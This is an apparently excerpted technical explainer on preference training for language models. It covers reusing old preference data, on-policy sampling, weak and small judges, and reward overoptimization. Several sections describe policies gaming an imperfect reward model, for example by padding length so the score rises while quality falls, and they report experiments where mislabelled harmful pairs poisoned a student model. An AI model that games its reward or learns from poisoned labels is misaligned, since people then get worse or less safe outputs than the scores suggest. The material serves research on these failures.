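Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model needs varied responses first and good ones later. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, the Llama responses added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback added 3.0. UltraFeedback's larger gain in the first round may be due to its variety, but it may also be due to the difference in quality between the two responses in each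 pair. That difference is probably larger in UltraFeedback, where the two responses come from different models, than between two responses by Llama.

Mixing both kinds of data may combine their advantages. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) trained each of two models in three ways: on UltraFeedback's responses, on the model's own responses, and on half of each, with the same number of pairs each time.

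| Responses | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Old | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Own | 15.2 | 27.3 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 29.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, training Llama on its own responses gave a higher win rate than training it on the old ones for requests about mathematics (by 5.7 points) and programming (7.0), but a lower one for creative writing (2.9) and recommendations (3.3). Each category contains only part of the benchmark's 805 prompts, so these differences are uncertain.

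The mixture doesn't show that weaker responses help a stronger model, because the old responses may have been the better ones here. The reward model scored the mixed training data much higher than responses sampled from Llama alone (−3.4 compared with −9.4). Consistent with this, Li and Khashabi got a further improvement by keeping only the best-scoring 40% of the old pairs before mixing.

Another option is to pair the model's own responses with responses from other models. *AIR* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using four of its responses and four from other models for each prompt. Training on these mixed pairs produced a score 1.38 points higher than training on only outside responses and 2.56 points higher than training on only Tülu's own. All the datasets had the same number of pairs and the same spread of quality differences within pairs, so neither explains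 the result.

Even a small share of the model's own outputs may help. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, making 10% of the data on-policy, with the model's outputs as the rejected responses, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were the best available, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weak. A 20% share did no better than 10% in either case.

### What the loop can't supply

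Two responses from one model are often similar, and sometimes begin with the same words. When both are refusals, for example, DPO can make refusal less likely, as it did in the experiments with Llama and Gemma. But displacement isn't inevitable. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the chosen responses in their mathematics runs lost little probability, and that adding an SFT term didn't help.

Forcing the model to vary its responses can make them worse. Li and Khashabi raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, and also explicitly asked Llama for different answers. Llama scored 26.9 after training on responses sampled at a temperature of 1, 26.2 at 3, and 21.4 with the explicit request.

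Training also tends to make the model's responses less varied. In Lanchantin's mathematics runs, the entropy of the next token fell sharply under both DPO and GRPO, and adding a loss term that rewards higher entropy didn't reliably prevent this. As the responses become more alike, the model learns less from each new round.

The model also has to produce a good response by chance before it can learn from one. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a correct answer 8% of the time, and 64 attempts will include one 47% of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even 64 attempts will include a correct answer less than 1% of the time. Problems that the model nearly always solves are also of little use, because they rarely produce a wrong answer to reject. In Lanchantin's training on mixed tasks, about half of the mathematics problems in each batch gave no usable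 pair.

A response from a person or another model can contain something the policy would almost never produce. This is the main reason to keep outside data for a strong model, but it applies only when the outside response is better than the policy's own in some respect, and most responses in an old dataset may not be.

The loop also takes a lot of compute. With 60,000 prompts and four responses each, a round requires generating and scoring 240,000 responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and usually another eight to generate responses. Semi-online training reduces the waiting, because other machines can generate the next responses in parallel, but it still needs that compute. The old human labels don't apply to the new responses, so the result depends on whether the judge can still rank those responses.

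### Three ways to reuse old prompts

A developer can resample both responses, keep the old chosen response as the new rejected one, or let a judge decide whether the old response or a new one is better. To compare these options, suppose the model's responses average 9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the old chosen responses average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both are normally distributed, and the judge is perfect.

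| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Quality delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 8.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Best and worst of four new responses | 9.31 | 8.69 | 0.62 |
| New response always over the old one | 9.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Better and worse of a new response and the old one | 9.02 | 7.98 | 1.04 |

Sampling both the chosen and rejected responses from the model gives the best chosen responses and makes it hard for the model to distinguish the two by style. The results for Llama-3 suggest that this is the natural default when a model's outputs are already much better than the responses in its preference data. The disadvantage is that the two responses differ little in quality, though drawing more samples can widen the gap.

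Always preferring the model's new response to the old one requires only one new response per prompt and no judge. This can work, since Llama improved slightly when Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's. But the old text is easy to recognize, so the policy may mostly learn to avoid its style. Lowering the probability of text that is already unlikely can also cause the squeezing effect. If the old response is a clumsy refusal and the new one complies with a harmful request, this method trains the model to comply.

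Letting a judge choose between the old and new responses avoids that mistake if the judge can tell when the model should refuse. The averages in the bottom two rows are almost the same because the old response beats a single new one on only about 7% of prompts, and the best of four new ones on about 2%. Most prompts don't need the old response, but the few where it wins may include the tasks the model no longer does well. Xu and colleagues chose their translation pairs in a similar way.

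A developer can combine the methods by generating four responses, adding the old chosen one and having a judge rank all five. If the old response ranks first, it stays the chosen one. Otherwise, the best new response becomes the chosen one, and a clearly worse new response becomes the rejected one. If the new responses are all about equally good, the old one can be the rejected response, provided the judge found it worse. No experiment has directly compared these methods on a model known to be much better than its old data, so a small trial on each type of prompt is worth running before resampling the whole set.

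## Can weaker judges and old reward models rank a stronger model's outputs?

Weaker judges and old reward models can rank a stronger model's outputs up to a point, but their rankings become less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses they learned from. A developer can train a reward model on old comparisons and let the policy learn from scores on its own outputs, so the policy never imitates the old chosen responses. But a reward model trained on pairs of responses whose quality was, for example, 8 and 6 must then distinguish a 9 from a 9.3, and those two may differ in ways that no old pair did.

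### When length stops tracking quality

Suppose old responses are 50 to 150 tokens long, and every extra 50 tokens adds a point of quality because longer responses answer more of the question. A reward model that divides length by 50 then ranks every old pair correctly. The current policy's responses have a quality of 9 and average 300 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. They already answer the whole question, so extra length doesn't improve them, and padding lowers quality by a point for every 150 tokens beyond 500.

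For two of the policy's own responses, this reward model picks the better one only half the time. Training follows its scores anyway. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and if lengths are normally distributed, this adds $50/\beta$ tokens to the average:

| $\beta$ | Average length | Reward model's score | True quality | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
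| Before training | 300 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 350 | 7 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 16 | 7 | 50 |

Mild optimization only makes the answers longer, and strong optimization makes them worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Testing the reward model on more old pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it ranks all of them correctly.

DPO has no separate reward model but can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models trained with DPO-type losses extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting the loss for length didn't stop quality from eventually falling, and may have made the decline worse.

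### How far a policy can follow an imperfect reward

Researchers call this reward overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

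When they picked the best of $n$ responses by proxy score, the gain in gold score followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL.

Selection on noise explains part of the shortfall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of a response's lead in score is noise. That would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The decline must have another cause, such as a feature that stops tracking quality.

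Stronger policies were no more vulnerable to overoptimization. With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, although the larger one gained less. This is encouraging for the use of weak judges, but the comparisons came from GPT-3 policies like the ones being optimized, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the comparisons come from much weaker models.

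More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement in average quality:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among responses, $K$ is the KL from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which are candidates for the new prompt, and the best of $N$ normally distributed responses is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

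They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ itself explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but with either logarithmic form, each doubling of the data adds little.

The theory treats every response outside the comparisons as average. If all the old responses are worse than the policy's usual ones, identifying the best of them doesn't help. Any benefit must then come from the reward model generalizing to new text, which the theory describes only through $p$.

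Overoptimization also happens in deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model at Meta. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually had win rates of 50% to 65%. On internal prompts, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, engagement fell by 2.9%. The team was trying to increase engagement, though it isn't the same as quality. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on user and internal prompts, as a warning.

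### Fresh comparisons each round

The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), gathering more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches and retraining the reward models before each new round of tuning. The developers warned that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without examples from the latest policy.

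They also tested other judges on pairs of Llama 2's own responses. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each judge ranked in the same order as people did.

| Judge | Llama 2 responses | Anthropic Helpful | Stanford Human Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 66.8 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 67.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | | |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2 | 72.0 | 80.0 |

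SteamSHP-XL ranked Reddit replies well but was close to chance on Llama 2's responses. Unfamiliar text is only part of the reason for the drop, because the Llama 2 pairs were also harder to rank. Meta's own reward model scored about 17 points lower on them than on the Reddit replies.

A reward model trained on fresh data can still struggle to rank similar responses. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with human annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they had rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar responses, and such pairs became more common as Llama 2 improved.

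Old comparisons can still be useful alongside new ones. Meta kept public datasets in its reward model's training data because they did no measurable harm and might make the model harder to exploit. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested keeping old comparisons over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold judge in place of people. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Training the reward model on all rounds worked best. That gave it more data, but training on a sample from all rounds, no larger than a single batch, also worked slightly better than training on the newest batch alone.

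The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the original SFT model was most reliable, while a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

By contrast, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes dropping older batches when training the model's vision component, for example after a change of base model. The two practices are compatible because Wolf and colleagues had little data, all from versions of one small model, whereas comparisons from a different base model may have much less in common with the current policy's outputs.

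### Reweighting the old comparisons

If new labels are too expensive, a developer can give more weight to old pairs of responses that the current policy might still write. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from the fact that a reward model of limited size can't match human preferences everywhere. Training makes it most accurate on responses like those in its data, so even unlimited data from the old policy won't make it as accurate as it could be on the new policy's responses.

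Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r)}$$

With enough data, this gives the same reward model as training on the new policy's responses would, without any new labels. They alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model with updated weights. The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries on TL;DR.

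| Policy | Ordinary reward model | Reweighted, two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |

On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weights. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO scored 59.6% and the full method scored 71.7%. But the full method also measures KL from the latest policy instead of the original one, and that change alone raised PPO's score to 67.5%.

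The weights are also nearly equal in practice, because Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to reduce their enormous variation. If a pair's two log-probabilities have fallen by 10 in total, its exact weight is about 0.00005, but raising it to that power gives 0.99. The retrained reward model is therefore trained on almost the same loss as before.

The method is even harder to apply to a typical old dataset. It requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it, which nobody can compute for human text or for a model that is no longer available. A much stronger policy would also give most old responses a tiny probability, so with exact weights only a few pairs would have any influence.

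*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which repeatedly adapts a reward model trained on old preferences to the current policy's responses. In its experiment, policies trained this way improved faster and did better on a separate test. Neither approach adds new information about which of the current responses people would prefer, so neither can fully replace new comparisons.

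### Choosing a judge close to the policy

A reward model also needs the policy's knowledge, so Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. A judge with less knowledge than the policy may prefer a confident fabrication to a correct answer that it doesn't recognize as true. This is a reason not to keep an old reward model for a new policy, even if its training comparisons are still sound.

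Training on responses from many strong models isn't a reliable substitute. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports training a preference model on responses from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama and Mistral models. It was only 56% accurate, which its developers attributed to the mismatch between those responses and the model they wanted to train.

The form of the judge may matter too. Most reward models score one response at a time, but some read two responses together and predict which is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that such a preference model should depend less on which policies generated its training data. If it learns perfectly, its prediction for a pair is the same whichever policies were used. A single score summarizes how a response compares with many others, so the best score can change depending on which responses it is compared with.

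This advantage may not appear with small models and limited data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* compared both kinds of judge, each with 0.5 billion parameters. Students averaged 66.9% on the paper's main measure when trained on the joint reader's labels, and 69.8% when trained on labels based on separate scores. But the judges labelled responses from the same datasets they had learned from, so the comparison didn't test how well they label a changing policy's outputs.

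### Small models as annotators

A judge can also be weaker than the model it helps to train. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) introduced a simple method in which a small model learns from human-labelled pairs and labels the remaining pairs, then a larger model trains on the small model's labels with DPO. The later paper on confidence reports that these labels sometimes worked as well as human ones or better.

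That paper, published in March 2026, adds a weight for each pair, $2\sigma(m) - 1$, where $m$ is the gap between the small model's scores for the two responses. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10, so uncertain labels have little influence.

The annotators learned from 30% of the human labels in three datasets and labelled the other 70%. The table shows how often a reward model scored the larger model's responses higher after preference training than before. A result of 50% means no improvement.

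| Labels used for DPO | OPT 125M labels for OPT 13B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B labels for Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4% | 73.7% |
| Small model | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Small model, weighted by confidence | 60.3% | 75.6% |

The differences are slight, and each result comes from a single training run. But the small Qwen annotator did about as well as people, even though it agreed with human labels only 62.5% of the time. A much larger version, with 7 billion parameters, agreed only slightly more often, at 65.7%.

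In another test, the researchers kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident. Students trained on these did better than students trained on human labels for all the pairs. The confident pairs may have contained clearer differences, so this result doesn't show that the small model judged better than people. Training on human labels for the same pairs would have separated the two explanations.

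In all these experiments, the annotator labelled existing responses, mostly from old datasets. The researchers also tried the harder task, in which the annotator ranked new responses that Qwen 2.5 3B wrote throughout training.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 3B | Judge | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing responses, weighted | Small annotator | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| New responses, weighted | Small annotator | 55.1% | 46.2% |
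| New responses, unweighted | Small annotator | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| New responses | Public reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

On summaries, the annotator made the student worse than it was before preference training. Confidence weighting hardly helped, since a judge can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar text. Size doesn't explain the failure, because the public reward model also had only 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the failure to the shift from the dataset's responses to the student's. Elsewhere, the paper gives higher scores for training on existing responses (73.3% and 62.7%), which would make the annotator's drop even larger.

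### Why ranking can be easier than writing

A judge can recognize the better of two answers without producing a good one itself. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 95% of the time, so it writes a fully correct solution only about 60% of the time. If two solutions differ in a single step, it can redo that step and pick the right solution about 95% of the time.

Random errors also matter less in a large dataset. If a judge is right on 65% of pairs and its mistakes are random, the correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, which leaves an average training signal in the right direction, 30% as strong as with perfect labels. Aouad and colleagues found that quality kept improving with more comparisons even when a third of the labels were randomly changed.

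Systematic errors don't cancel out. In the confidence paper, the student became less safe when harmful responses were deliberately mislabelled as preferred in the annotator's training data. As the mislabelled pairs rose from 5% to 20% of the data, the student's score on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it.

Ranking also stops being easier when the judge can't do the decisive step. In the calculation example, a judge that can't redo the step has to rely on something else, such as tone or length. The same happens when both answers are good and differ only in a detail the judge doesn't understand. These cases become more common as the policy improves.

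A judge's accuracy is therefore best measured on pairs of the current policy's responses, with close pairs counted separately. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every Llama 2 batch for this purpose. A developer can test an old reward model this way before training with it, as long as people or an automatic check can still tell which response is better.
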